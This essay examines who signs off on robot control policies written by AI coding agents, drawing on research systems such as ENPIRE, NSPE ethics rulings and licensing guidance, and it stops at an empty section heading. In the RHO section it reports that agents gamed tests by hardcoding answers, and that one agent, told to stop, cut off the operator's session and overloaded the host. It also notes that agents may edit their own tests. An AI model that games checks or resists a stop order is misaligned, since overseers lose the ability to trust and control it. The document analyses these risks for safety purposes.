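# Who signs off when an AI agent writes the control policy a robot runs

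## Controllers written by AI agents, and what it means to approve one

A control policy is the software that turns a robot's sensor readings into commands for its motors. For a factory arm, the policy may be a program that finds a part in a camera image, works out a grip and sends the arm a series of target positions. It may also be a neural network that turns the image directly into movements, with no program in between for a person to read.

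Until recently, people wrote robots' control programs and set up their training. Coding agents now do a good part of both. These are AI systems that write software, run it, read the errors and revise it over many steps with little human input. An agent-authored policy is a control policy whose code, training or settings came mainly from such an agent. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work and identifies testing as the bottleneck. Ordinary software usually comes with tests that an agent can easily rerun after every edit. For a robot program, someone must build the test, each trial takes robot time or simulation, and the verdict on whether the robot succeeded can be wrong. The survey cites a comparison of thirteen AI detectors that make this judgment. The best reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5.

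An agent's success in a simulator it can rewind is weak evidence of how it will do on a real machine. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on hard simulated tasks, 391 of them under two conditions. On those 391, the strongest agent, GPT-6 Astra, solved 77% when it could read the simulator's full state and reset at will, but 30% when it had only the robot's sensors and, on most tasks, no resets.

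### The control policy and the safety function

A control policy directs the robot to carry out its task. Safety functions, such as a protective stop, protect people while it does so, and the risk to them would rise if one failed. On industrial machines, a safety controller with its own hardware and software carries out these functions regardless of what the control policy commands.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui et al., 2026) divides a safety function into detection, evaluation and reaction. In the paper's test cell, a light curtain detects a person crossing the open side, and a fail-safe controller evaluates the signal and triggers a stop. In a conventional machine, switches called contactors then cut the power. For a Siemens emergency stop that the paper uses as a reference, the estimated rate of dangerous failures is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per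 hour for detection and 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour for evaluation. A chain of this class can reach PL e, the highest of five performance levels, and SIL 3, the third of four safety integrity levels. Engineers use these two scales to rate the reliability of safety functions. The control policy itself doesn't need a failure rate estimate, as long as the stop works however the policy behaves.

This arrangement doesn't work for humanoids, because a walking robot falls over when its power is cut, possibly onto someone. Its safe state is a balanced standstill, which its own control policy has to hold, so the policy becomes part of the safety function. Ding and colleagues leave that part of their cell uncertified. They also gave the robot a lidar-based obstacle stop, but kept it out of the safety argument because nobody had established its reliability or independence. Similarly, an agent might add a line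 of code to a policy to halt the arm when a person appears. That line may be useful, but it does not count as a safety function until someone has established that it is reliable and independent.

Even for a fixed arm, a reviewer cannot judge the policy alone. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), tests of a learned policy or a software guardrail give evidence about a component, whereas conformity with the standards applies to the integrated system under its operating conditions. The reviewer is therefore approving a machine that runs the policy at a given speed and with given guards.

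### Three forms of agent-authored policy

An agent can hand over fixed code, hand over a fixed trained network, or keep writing code while the robot works. The first two are called frozen policies. The three cases differ a good deal in what a reviewer could inspect.

The system in *RHO* (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) produces frozen source code. A coding agent takes a repository (a folder of program files), edits several files at once, runs the result in a simulator and reads the error messages. The revised repository is kept only if its total reward on a small batch of tasks beats that of the version it came from. The team then deploys the kept version with the highest average reward on a validation set. On Robosuite, a simulated benchmark of manipulation tasks, that version succeeded in 490 of 700 trials (70%), with no language model writing code during the task. The previous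 best system scored 68.29% and called a model up to 66 times per attempt.

The project's page describes a "frozen, readable codebase you can inspect", and a reviewer could find, for instance, the rule that accepts a grasp only if the arm can reach both the grasping and the lifting position. But the code also calls neural networks to recognise objects, which the reviewer cannot read. The reward does not measure danger to bystanders, and every trial took place in simulation. In early runs, the agents cheated by writing answers for particular trials into the code. One agent, told to stop, cut off the operator's remote session and overloaded the host computer. The team then isolated the scoring system from the agents. Anyone who approves a policy based on its test results has to know whether the agent had access to the tests.

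Frozen code has also run on physical robots. In *PyRUA-Dex* (2026), a two-armed robot executes only frozen programs, though the researchers use each round's errors to correct the simulation before the agent revises the program again. *Learning and Transferring Closed-Loop Robot Software* (2026) describes a humanoid that closes drawers and refrigerator doors using code an agent optimised in simulation.

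The system in *HARBOR* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) produces a neural network instead. Agents build the simulated task, write the reward that defines success, and run and tune the training. The researchers then put the trained network on a real robot. A reviewer could read the task specification, reward code, settings and logs, and watch videos of the simulated attempts, but the network itself consists of numerical weights. The log of an agent's edits in *From Digital to Physical* (2026) gives an idea of what training records contain. In it, the agent limited the size of training updates at one point and enlarged the network at another. A reviewer can learn how the training went from such entries, but very little about what the arm will do when someone's hand gets in its way.

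The evidence for a trained network therefore has to come from trials, and simulated trials can mislead badly. One HARBOR policy lifted a box in every simulated attempt but in only two of ten real ones. Another, for grasping with a robot hand, succeeded in 97% of simulated attempts and nine of ten real ones. HARBOR's automatic checks catch many engineering faults, but its developers state that the checks do not guarantee a correct policy. Agents can also improve policies on the robots themselves, as they do on eight two-armed stations in *ENPIRE* (2026).

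In *ACAP* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), several coding agents share one robot, perhaps one for each arm, under a lead agent that can take over. They observe the scene, write a program, run it, then observe again and rewrite it. Every trial began with fresh sessions and no task programs from earlier trials, so the code that moved the arms did not exist beforehand. Before a trial, a reviewer could inspect the model, its instructions and the framework's rules, such as the rule that each arm takes commands only from the agent currently in charge of it. Afterwards, a reviewer could read the programs, observations, messages and robot feedback, which the team kept from 162 trials. In one trial, the lead agent concluded that a milk carton had slipped from the grippers. Another agent wrote a program to track the carton's printed features and found that it had risen about 19 millimetres after a commanded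 lift of 20, and the lead agent changed its diagnosis.

That record would serve an investigator well, but it comes too late for someone who must sign before the robot starts. That person could approve only the limits within which the agents may act. ACAP's limits were minimal. Human operators monitored safety, and the framework had no dedicated layer to check planned motions for collisions.

Some systems freeze only part of the policy. Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Make Code as Policy Great Again*, freeze a set of agent-written tools, such as "pick and place", and let a model choose the next tool during the task. Two models that chose after every step succeeded in 56% of episodes, compared with 24% for programs written in advance with the same tools. The sample was small, and RHO's result points the other way, so it is unclear whether freezing a policy reduces performance. Where it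 does, a plant will have a commercial reason to let a model choose during the task, which is the form hardest to review in advance.

### Seal, declaration, certificate and liability

People use "approval" to mean several acts by different parties. The table compares three of them with a court's finding of liability, which people often confuse with approval.

| Act | Who acts | When | What the act asserts |
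|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's seal | A licensed engineer, the engineer of record | Before the design goes out for use | The design is competent work, done under this engineer's direction |
| Declaration of conformity | The manufacturer | Before the machine goes on sale or into service in the EU | This machine meets the EU laws that apply to it |
| Certificate | An independent assessor | After an examination, usually before sale | The version examined meets the named requirements |
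| Finding of liability | A court | After an injury and a lawsuit | This party must pay for the harm |

The engineer stakes a professional licence on the seal and may use it only after having responsible charge, meaning direct control over the engineering decisions. Many factory machines in the United States carry no seal, because most states exempt engineers who design products for their own employer. The declaration of conformity is the manufacturer's own statement. For a robot cell, the manufacturer is often the integrator, the company that combines the arm, tools, guards and programs into a working system. For most machines, no outsider checks the declaration first. EU law requires a notified body, an independent organisation with official authority to assess products, only for certain kinds of machine. Other manufacturers pay for a certificate because their customers want one.

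Each of these approvals covers a set of drawings, a machine, or a numbered version of the software as it was on a particular day. If the software changes a month later, the approval no longer describes the machine in use, even though it still looks valid and nobody has withdrawn it.

Courts assign liability after an injury. They can order a company to pay even if it signed nothing, and a valid certificate does not stop an injured person from suing. The rules are unsettled for highly autonomous robots. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Embodied AI* that such machines need new rules on accountability and liability, and ask whom a patient should blame when a robotic surgeon removes a healthy organ by mistake.

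### A hypothetical packing cell

Suppose a plant has an ordinary cell in which a robot arm packs parts. People enter the cell to clear jams, and when a laser scanner detects them, a separate safety controller stops the arm. Overnight, a coding agent proposes a change that raises the arm's speed from 0.5 to 1.0 metres per second. The tests pass, and a supervisor clicks "merge", which accepts the change into the main version of the software.

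The agent has not changed the scanner or the safety controller, and both work as before. But an arm moving twice as fast has four times the kinetic energy and generally takes longer to stop, so the scanner has to detect a person from farther away. With the scanner's settings unchanged, the arm may now stop too late, even with no fault in the code.

The supervisor's click recorded that someone with permission let the change through. No engineer sealed the faster design that night, no manufacturer signed a declaration for it, and no assessor examined it. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, point out that software companies designed merge approval around a human author, whom a reviewer could question later about what they did and why. An agent can't be questioned this way once its session ends. Both work for JFrog, which sells software-delivery tools, so they have an interest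 in the problem, but their description is accurate.

Reading the code more closely might not have helped. A change from 0.5 to 1.0 is easy to see, but it is harder to know that the scanner's placement depended on the old number. With larger changes, even reading all the code becomes impractical. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a healthcare platform whose operator, with no formal training in software engineering, could not realistically review all the code her agent wrote. The paper also notes that coding agents may modify their own tests.

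*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a more careful approach at an imaginary company, RobotCorp, whose robots share a workspace with people. RobotCorp already has a safety argument that it considers adequate for human-written code. Before it adopts a coding agent, it asks its safety team what new failures the agent could cause, whether through mistakes or scheming. Nobody has asked this about the packing cell, where the arm is already running at the new speed. If the arm strikes someone who has gone in to clear a jam, a court may have to decide who pays. Who approved the policy is a simpler question, and it can be asked before anyone is hurt.

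## ENPIRE: coding agents that train policies on real robots

*ENPIRE* is a system in which coding agents train control policies on physical robots. Researchers at NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley built it to automate the resetting and scoring that people normally do between a robot's attempts at a task. When a robot learns to push a pin into a hole, for example, someone has to pull the pin out after each attempt and note whether it went in. The researchers first had agents automate this work, and people assessed the result. The agents then rewrote the training code and ran the robots on their own.

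### Stage one: the limits, the reset and the success check

For each task, agents write the software that limits the robot, resets the scene and decides whether an attempt succeeded. They revise it in response to people's feedback.

The limits restrict the arms' positions and movements. A policy that exceeds a limit fails the trial at once, and the robot resets. The paper discusses damage to grippers, parts and fixtures, but does not mention people near the arms. In a factory, these limits would not by themselves count as a safety function.

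The reset program puts the scene back for the next trial. When the task is to seat a graphics card (GPU) in a motherboard, the program finds the board and the slot in the camera image, grips the card, checks the grip through the motor torque, pulls the card out and carries it to a waiting position. On tasks like this, the reset leaves the robot at the start of the hardest phase. When the task is to insert a pin, for example, the trial starts just before the pin goes in, so the success rate reflects how well the robot inserts the pin much more than how well it fetches it.

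The success check scores each attempt 1 for success or 0 for failure. People record a few minutes of successes and failures and set targets for the check's precision (the share of claimed successes that are real), recall (the share of real successes it detects) and speed. An agent then writes and tunes the check. In the zip-tie task, the agent may study its mistakes on a labelled test set but may not train on that set or alter the scoring. Its finished check uses two cameras to judge whether the strap passes through the head of the tie, because a single view can mislead. For pins, an agent combined visual alignment, insertion depth and force at the gripper.

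The team then freezes all of this software. In stage two, the agents can call it but not edit it.

### Stage two: agents and robots without people

Each agent now receives a task description, a training codebase it may edit and a robot. Its prompt sets a goal of 100% success over each window of 50 consecutive episodes. The agent reads research papers, changes the code, starts trials, and studies the videos and logs. It can train a neural network to imitate demonstrations (behaviour cloning), let the network improve by trial and error against the success check (reinforcement learning), or write the policy as ordinary code. The researchers switched off the requests for a person to approve individual commands and gave the agents unrestricted internet access.

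The fleet has eight identical stations, each with two arms, cameras, a workstation and its own agent. The agents share work through Git, which records every version of a set of files, and they choose which of each other's changes to copy or merge. A finished policy may therefore combine the work of several agents. The Git history is the main record of what each station tried.

The paper covers four tasks: sliding a T-shaped block onto a target without gripping it (Push-T), putting pins into 4-millimetre holes, seating the graphics card, and cutting the tail off a zip tie. The team compared three agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code with K2.6. Going from one robot station to eight cut the time to a full score on Push-T from about five hours to two, and the time to near-perfect pin insertion from more than an hour and a half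 to about 40 minutes. The larger fleet also used disproportionately more tokens (the units of text that language models process), and each robot was idle more of the time.

*ENPIRE* reports a headline success rate of 99%. Its project page labels this figure "pass@8", meaning that the robot completed the task within eight attempts. The paper's abstract and The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents* both give the 99% without that condition. The researchers have a reasonable case for counting retries. A robot that notices a failed insertion and recovers is useful, and because each retry follows an observed failure, the eight attempts are not independent. Still, the condition makes a large difference. If the attempts were independent, a policy that succeeded only 44% of the time on a single attempt would reach 99% within eight.

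The weakest result was on Push-T, which all three agents solved in simulation but two failed on the real robot. In simulation, Codex and Claude Code reached 95% in about two hours, and Kimi Code took twice as long. The researchers blame the failures on friction, arm dynamics and block movement, which vary between trials and machines. A reviewer who saw only the simulation results would have had no grounds for rejecting any of the three agents' policies.

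Newer systems with newer models do better, though a gap remains. *SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026), which shares a researcher with ENPIRE, points out that untested code can cause collisions and that ENPIRE needs carefully engineered resets, success checks and safety monitoring for its long runs. In SimEX, agents do most of their practice in simulation and then spend about ten minutes per task on the robot, in one session that an operator can watch. The resulting programs succeeded in 26 of 30 physical trials. *RESET* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds a real scene in simulation from a single demonstration and lets an agent practise there. The programs succeeded in 97% of simulated trials with the robot used for the demonstrations, and in 80% of 280 physical trials across four robots.

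### Who decided what

The table lists the decisions in ENPIRE that bear on safety or on the acceptance of a policy.

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Tasks, robots and cameras | Researchers |
| Limits on the arms' positions and movements | Agents wrote them, with human feedback |
| Use of a force-limited gripper | Researchers |
| Recorded examples of success and failure | People |
| Required precision, recall and speed of the success check | People |
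| How the check tells success from failure | Agents, within those targets |
| How the scene resets and where a trial begins | Agents wrote the program, with human feedback |
| Freezing the limits, reset and check before stage two | Researchers |
| Eight attempts per trial and 50 successes in a row | Researchers |
| No approval of individual commands, open internet access | Researchers |
| Training method, data, settings and code | Agents |
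| When to run the robot and which version to keep | Agents |
| Whether a particular trial succeeded | The agent-written check |

The paper describes no step at which a person examined a finished policy and accepted it. People decided beforehand what conditions the agents would work under and what score they had to reach. That division of labour is sensible for research, but a company that used one of these policies in a plant would have a test result and a Git history without anyone's sign-off. The paper does not discuss who would pay if an arm hurt someone.

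The agents' contributions include the gripper, whose force limit the researchers call essential. The fleet runs unattended, so the gripper has to stall on a bad contact instead of pushing hard enough to cause damage. But the limit is a commanded torque value, and the paper lists gripper torque among the things agents can command. It mentions no ceiling that an agent cannot raise. A safety engineer would want to know whether one exists, because the limit would not restrain a control policy that could change it.

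People decided how accurate the success check had to be, and agents decided what it looked at. ENPIRE reports that the agent's zip-tie check met the speed target of 150 milliseconds, but gives no precision or recall. Even a good score on the recorded examples would not show that the check works on trained policies, because people made the recordings before those policies existed. A policy that trains against the check for hours may produce outcomes that none of the recordings contain. If the check mistakes one of them for success, training will favour it. When agents write both the check and the policies, the same misunderstanding of the task can end up in both. All eight stations in ENPIRE use the same check, so they would share its errors.

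Sun and colleagues show how this can happen. A program that knocked a carton flat scored 100% under a loosely worded criterion. In their own system, software derives the criterion from the final state of the demonstration, and a person confirms it once. After that, the criterion is read-only and hidden from the program that controls the robot. The person's review changed the criterion for one of the eight tasks, in which a box has to end upright.

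ENPIRE's freeze gives similar protection once stage two has begun, but it doesn't settle who may change the test afterwards. For one set of comparisons, the researchers themselves loosened the Push-T criterion by enlarging the target region and accepting a block within ten degrees of the right angle. They disclose this, and it was a fair choice for comparing agents. In a plant, however, policies approved before and after such a change would have met different standards, even if the reported success rate was still 100%. Each new version of a policy also needs its own test, because agents freely merge each other's work and a run of 50 successes counts only for the exact version that produced it.

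### What 50 successes in a row show

Suppose a team freezes a policy, tests it once on 50 independent trials, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *q*, the probability of that result is (1 − *q*)^50, which drops to 5% when *q* is about 0.058. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the policy fails in fewer than about 5.8% of trials. Lowering that bound to 1% would take 299 trials without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% would take 2,995. Engineers rate safety functions in dangerous failures per hour, at levels far below what a test of this size could establish.

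The bound also assumes the success check is always right. If the check wrongly passed one failure in five, the bound on the true failure rate would rise from 5.8% to about 7.3%.

As a single test, 50 successes in a row is fairly demanding. A policy that succeeds 95% of the time has a 0.95^50, or 7.7%, chance of passing. But if it can take 20 separate tests, its chance of passing at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.077)^20, or about 80%. If any unbroken run of 50 counts, the same policy needs about 240 trials on average, and a policy that succeeds 90% of the time needs about 1,930. So an agent that keeps running trials will eventually record 50 straight successes with a policy that fails one trial in 20, and nobody looking only at the successful run could tell. The wording of ENPIRE's prompt, "each window", might require more than one such run, but the paper's account of pin insertion requires only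 50 consecutive successes.

ENPIRE's agents also repeatedly change the policy between tests and keep the versions that score best, so the winning score is likely to be partly luck. For pin insertion, the researchers plot the agents' best success rates, averaged over the team, and a best score can rise by chance but never fall. The tree of ideas behind that plot has labels running up to 86. Adding a behaviour-cloning term to the training raised the score by 10.8 percentage points. A timeline on the project page also shows a 12.5-point gain labelled "Re-evaluate". If the label means what it suggests, measuring again raised the score more than any listed change to the training did.

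The remedy is to freeze the policy, test it once under conditions not used during development, and report the result whatever it is. Sun and colleagues do this in simulation. Their agents practise on one set of object layouts and use another to decide which revisions to keep. The final program is then tested once on 50 held-out layouts. On four of the eight tasks it succeeded on all 50, so the 5.8% bound on the failure rate is valid for each of those tasks, though only in simulation. Physical tests of this kind take robot time, and small ones leave the failure rate uncertain. The 26 successes in 30 that Hu and colleagues report are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

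Even a perfect estimate of the success rate would leave out much that matters to someone standing nearby. Under the eight-attempt rule, a trial counts as a success even if the robot jams a pin against the board seven times before inserting it on the eighth attempt. If the plant with the packing cell had required 50 clean runs before anyone merged the agent's change, the faster arm might well have passed. But if nobody stepped into the cell during those runs, they would not show whether the arm stops in time.

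### A conventional controller built with an agent

People kept more of the decisions in a smaller project with a UR5e, a widely used robot arm. Comsysto Reply's *Post-Qualification Contribution*, a post on the Open Robotics forum, describes how a two-person team from the software consultancy worked with a coding agent for six weeks in their spare time. They were competing in a contest to insert fibre-optic connectors into a board whose layout varied from trial to trial. They worked entirely in Gazebo, a robot simulator.

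The team built a controller from explicit rules to insert the connector, though most competitors could be expected to train a neural network. The controller finds the port in the camera image, lines up above it, and descends while monitoring the force. When it touches something, it has to determine whether the connector has met the opening or only bumped the board. It then searches nearby, pushes gently, and either confirms the insertion or backs off and tries again.

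The agent wrote much of the image processing, as well as benchmark scripts and tools for inspecting runs. At first the team let it propose, test and keep changes in a mostly autonomous loop, much as ENPIRE does, and this worked well while there were easy gains. Later the loop kept refining approaches that the team should have dropped. Gains that changes showed in isolation disappeared when the whole controller ran again. The agent also made wrong assumptions about contact and geometry, and it often failed to notice that it lacked information. The team had to supply details of the simulator, the sensors' coordinate frames and the shape of the connectors.

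So the two people took back the decisions about which approach to pursue, which evidence to trust, and which idea to run next on their one rented machine. They write that coding agents had greatly reduced the work of implementation but not of validation. Often a score changed and neither they nor the agent knew why, so they had the agent build a tool that pulled images from the important moments of a trial.

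The team also didn't write the test that decided its place in the contest. Under the official rules of Intrinsic, the robotics company behind the contest, software scored the entries and judges evaluated them. The team finished 65th of 160, with a score of 112.75. Its best internal result had been 151.71, but the team treated that as a peak rather than the controller's typical score, because results varied between runs and the controller was still changing. An agent told to stop at the first score above 150 would have stopped at that run and reported success.

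This is one team's account of its own work, and the agent helped write it. No physical arm moved, so nobody had to choose a force limit or decide where a person could stand. The controller was readable in principle, but by the end it had grown into one large block of code. The team suspects that working at a distance from the code made it easier to put off the cleanup. A reviewer would have found the code hard to read, but could at least have asked two people why the controller descends when it does and which alternatives they had tried and abandoned.

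## NSPE Case 24-2: an engineer seals a design drafted by AI

In ENPIRE, people set the agents' working conditions and target score beforehand, but the paper doesn't describe anyone accepting the finished policies. An engineer in the United States who seals a design must do more than set conditions and a target, because the seal requires responsible charge of the work.

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) applied this requirement to AI in Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. Its Board of Ethical Review considers facts about unnamed parties and decides whether an engineer followed the society's code of ethics. The board's rulings are advisory because only state licensing boards can grant or revoke a licence. NSPE (2025) announced this ruling in its September newsletter.

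### The report and the plans

A client hired an environmental engineer to write a report on a chemical contaminant at a site the engineer had monitored for over a year, including an analysis of groundwater data. The client also wanted plans and specifications for changing the site's groundwater infrastructure. The engineer was less confident as a writer, and the mentor who used to review the drafts had retired. So the engineer drafted the report with open-source AI software and the plans with a newly released AI drafting tool the engineer had never used.

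The engineer checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching for phrases the software might have copied. The engineer gave the plans a cursory review and made a few adjustments to suit the site. The client thought the report read as if two people had written it, but asked only for minor edits. The client also found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations.

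The board answered three questions. The first was whether using AI for the report was ethical, and the board found that it was in part. The engineer knew the subject and had checked the text, so the report remained under the engineer's direction and control. But the engineer had left out technical citations and had uploaded the client's information without permission, which the board regarded as putting it in the public domain.

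On the plans, the board found nothing wrong with using a drafting tool as such. The engineer acted unethically by failing to keep responsible charge of the tool and its output before sealing the plans. (The statement of facts mentions a seal only on the report, but the board's conclusion assumes one on the plans too.)

On the last question, the board concluded that the engineer had no duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract imposed one, though engineers should consider disclosure when AI plays a significant role. But in its discussion, the board wrote that AI "fundamentally shaped the report and design documents, warranting disclosure" under the rule on giving credit. The conclusion would let an engineer keep quiet about an agent that wrote a robot's policy. That seems unwise, because a safety team like RobotCorp's cannot ask what new failures an agent might cause if nobody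 has mentioned the agent.

### What responsible charge requires

Under NSPE's position statement on responsible charge, the engineer must be "actively engaged in the engineering process, from conception to completion". The engineer must either make the engineering decisions personally or supervise and control the people who make them. Reviewing documents others have prepared, without having taken part in the design, is not enough. The supervisor who merged the packing cell's new speed saw the change only once it was finished, so he or she would fail this test even with an engineering licence.

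The board's approval of the report is hard to reconcile with this definition, because the engineer's main contribution was to review a draft the software had written. The engineer had also gathered the material and guided the draft with prompts, which may count as taking part, but the engineer had supplied the material for the plans too. The two jobs differed most clearly in how carefully the engineer checked the result, so in practice the board gave review more weight than the definition does.

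The board also compared directing an AI to directing an intern. The engineer should set guidelines and constraints for the solution, then question the result, and accept it only if they understand it and find that it meets professional standards.

### Earlier rulings on delegation and software

The board had ruled on ordinary delegation in Case 86-2. The chief engineer of a large firm sealed plans prepared by his staff, only some of whom were licensed. He helped set the concept and design requirements and answered technical questions during design. The firm had too many projects for him to check every design in detail, and he trusted the people he had hired. The board decided it was unethical for him to seal the plans.

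Many engineers objected that this made normal practice unethical, and the board relaxed its position in 1990 in Case 90-6, *Use Of Cadd System*. It allowed engineers to seal plans other people had prepared, with or without computer-aided drafting and design, if they had checked the plans "in some detail". The board already expected AI to follow, and it warned that engineers might adopt a computer's solution without fully understanding it, because the system had worked well for them before. Engineers would face the same temptation with a policy that had succeeded 50 times in a row.

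In Case 98-3, *Use Of CD-ROM For Highway Design*, a chemical engineer bought a disc advertised as letting anyone design a highway by pointing and clicking, and then began offering to design and build facilities. The board found this unethical because the engineer had no background in such work and the disc could not make up for that. Citing this ruling in Case 24-2, the board noted that the environmental engineer was competent but had erred by relying on the plans without proper oversight. A robotics engineer who merges an agent's code after a glance would be making the same mistake. A plant supervisor who did this with no training in machine safety would be closer to the chemical engineer.

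### An engineer who sets the limits but doesn't read the code

Suppose the packing plant employs a licensed engineer. Before the agent starts work, she sets the arm's maximum speed, the region it may enter and the force its gripper may use, and has the safety controller enforce all three. She also confirms that the scanner stops the arm in time at the maximum speed. The agent then rewrites the policy every night within those limits, and she reads none of the code. Is she in responsible charge of the policy?

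One can reasonably argue that she is. The definition lets others make decisions under an engineer's control, and the board's advice on directing an AI begins with constraints. In a ruling on fire sprinklers, NSPE's board told an engineer not to seal a layout that a contractor had developed alone. It wanted the engineer to start by assessing the hazards and the possible forms of protection, as the plant's engineer did. She also made the most important decision in the original example, which was how fast the arm may move given where the scanner is.

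Engineers also don't usually read the code of their tools. SGH's *Seven Questions on Artificial Intelligence and Its Use by AEC Design Professionals* (2024), written by a structural engineer and a lawyer, points out that engineers already size beams with analysis software, and that this is still engineering because they make the decisions. If the agent delivers a neural network, she would learn almost nothing from reading it.

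But most of the precedents are against her. The chief engineer in Case 86-2 also set the requirements and answered questions during the work. Even the relaxed 1990 rule would not have helped him, because he had not checked the plans in detail. In the sprinkler ruling, the engineer was supposed to prepare the design documents after considering the hazards. An engineer who supervises an intern has to understand the result as well as set the constraints.

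NSPE's board took a similar view of an engineer whose firm drew up plans to repair underground utility lines. The client, a public agency, had chosen every repair method and had not shared data on the lines' condition. The engineer reviewed the drawings but could not verify the choice of methods, so the board ruled that sealing the drawings would be unethical. The plant's engineer would know just as little about the reasons for the agent's choices.

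The comparison with beam software is also weaker than it looks. An engineer can test an analysis program on known problems and then use the same version for years, whereas the agent writes a new program every night. Her limits cover only the dangers she thought of, so a policy could obey every limit and still let go of a heavy part in mid-swing.

Under the existing rulings, she does not have responsible charge of the policy. But none of them requires an engineer to read every line of code. She might qualify if she examined the agent's changes, tested the policy against the hazards she had identified, and rejected any version she could not explain. It is an open question what checking a neural network "in some detail" would mean.

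She could still seal the part of the design she controlled. In *Equipment Design Certification*, NSPE's board recalled an engineer who had sealed a manufacturer's drawings of an alarm system along with an interface the engineer had designed. The board had advised sealing only the interface. Similarly, the plant's engineer could seal the calculations and drawings for the scanner, the limits and the safety controller, and leave the policy unsealed. The board also noted that some states let engineers seal documents they have "critically examined and evaluated", so a thorough review of the policy might be enough in those states.

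### What licensing boards ask

Licensing boards have so far treated AI as another tool under their existing rules. In its *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024), the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors told licensees to review AI outputs for accuracy and completeness and to stay within their field of competence. The board decided that current law was adequate.

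North Carolina's board asks for more in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025). Engineers should not use AI on a project unless they are already competent in that kind of work through education and experience. They should supervise the work in progress as well as the final product, and be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions. They should also keep records of all data inputs, processing methods, assessments of the AI tool and validation procedures. If a dispute arises, the engineer has to prove responsible charge, according to 2026 training slides from the state's transportation department (NCDOT).

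An agent's logs and Git history would supply much of this record. Other requirements fit robot software badly. Engineers may give an AI system only data they have verified, but ENPIRE's agents had unrestricted access to the internet. The engineer must also be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". An engineer can recalculate a pipe size or a stopping distance by hand, but not the weights of a trained network. Taken literally, the guidelines would prevent a North Carolina engineer from sealing any learned policy. The board may not have had such software in mind, since its examples of records are calculations, drawings and data.

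The newest board guidance is Idaho's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), a letter the state's board sent to licensees in January. It enclosed a position statement from the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES). The state licensing boards belong to this council, which writes model laws for them and runs the licensing exams. Its statement, adopted in 2025, calls for independent checks of AI outputs before anyone implements them, and urges the boards to develop specific guidelines or rules. Idaho's board noted that the statement was not part of state law or rule, and said it expected more guidance or regulation in the coming years. The Texas opinion and North Carolina's guidelines interpret existing rules and likewise add no binding ones.

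None of this guidance specifies when a change made by an agent requires a new seal. The closest provision is a clause in a model rule that invalidates a digital signature if any data in the signed document change. NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) includes a proposal to drop that clause. Even with the clause in force, it applies only to the signed document. Doubling the arm's speed by changing 0.5 to 1.0 would have voided the engineer's signature if she had signed a file containing the control policy, but not if she had signed only a drawing of the cell.

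### Why robots rarely carry a seal

NCEES's model law defines engineering broadly enough to include the design of machines and systems that could affect public safety. But most states exempt in-house product design under what is known as the industrial exemption. Texas and California, for example, exempt a manufacturer's work on its own products. The company is responsible for the product, much as a manufacturer in the EU is when it signs a declaration of conformity. A robot maker can therefore release a new control policy without an engineer of record.

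The exemptions vary, and an integrator that designs cells for other companies may not qualify in every state. Building rules can also require a licensed engineer. In the equipment case, the state building commissioner's office required a licensed professional's signature before a public body could install a new machine.

Few software engineers have sought a licence. NCEES introduced a licensing exam in software engineering in 2013, but in February 2018 its board decided to end it after the April 2019 sitting. By then NCEES had held the exam five times, for 81 candidates in all, and only 19 people registered for the 2018 sitting. NSPE, which had helped develop the exam, reported the decision in *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018).

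One obstacle was the general exam in engineering fundamentals that candidates had to pass first. According to IEEE-USA InSight, many competent software engineers had backgrounds that did not prepare them for it. Those who can pass it can still seek a licence through the computer engineering exam, which covers embedded software, the kind that runs inside machines. Bringing back the software exam would be difficult. A motion for NCEES's 2026 meeting would require an accredited degree programme, a national society to support the exam, and letters from at least ten licensing boards showing a need for it.

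### Whether control software should carry a seal

In its position statement on AI, NSPE argues that people who design, develop or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same licensing standards as professional engineers. It also wants upgrades held to the same standard of care as the first launch, which would apply to a control policy that an agent revises overnight. In comments to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, NSPE proposed giving a licensed or certified person the authority to approve or reject aspects of an AI project.

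NSPE's members would gain work from such rules, but the proposal addresses a real weakness in the packing cell, where the supervisor had no professional duty to understand the change. A careless engineer of record, by contrast, could lose a licence. Under NSPE's code, an engineer whose employer insists on plans that violate engineering standards must notify the authorities and withdraw from the project. An injured worker would also know whose design it was. According to SGH's article, the engineer's firm remains responsible for errors in sealed documents, while software vendors' terms disclaim liability for what their products generate.

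The main objection is that eight ENPIRE stations can revise their policies around the clock, and no engineer could follow every version from conception to completion. An employer that needed a seal on each one would be tempted to find someone willing to sign without looking, which NSPE condemns as "plan-stamping". SGH's article notes that people get tired and distracted when they check work. For very large outputs, it suggests that AI could do some of the checking better than people and point engineers to the places that need attention.

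For a fixed arm, sealing every policy would also waste much of the engineer's effort, because people's safety depends mainly on the scanner, the safety controller and the limits it enforces. It would make more sense to require a seal on those, and a new seal whenever a policy needs to exceed the limits. With an enforced limit of 0.5 metres per second, the supervisor could have merged the agent's change, and the arm would not have moved faster than that until an engineer had reconsidered the scanner. This would not work for a humanoid, because its control policy is part of the safety function, so the engineer would have to take charge of the policy too.

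## IEC 61508: can code written by a language model be certified?

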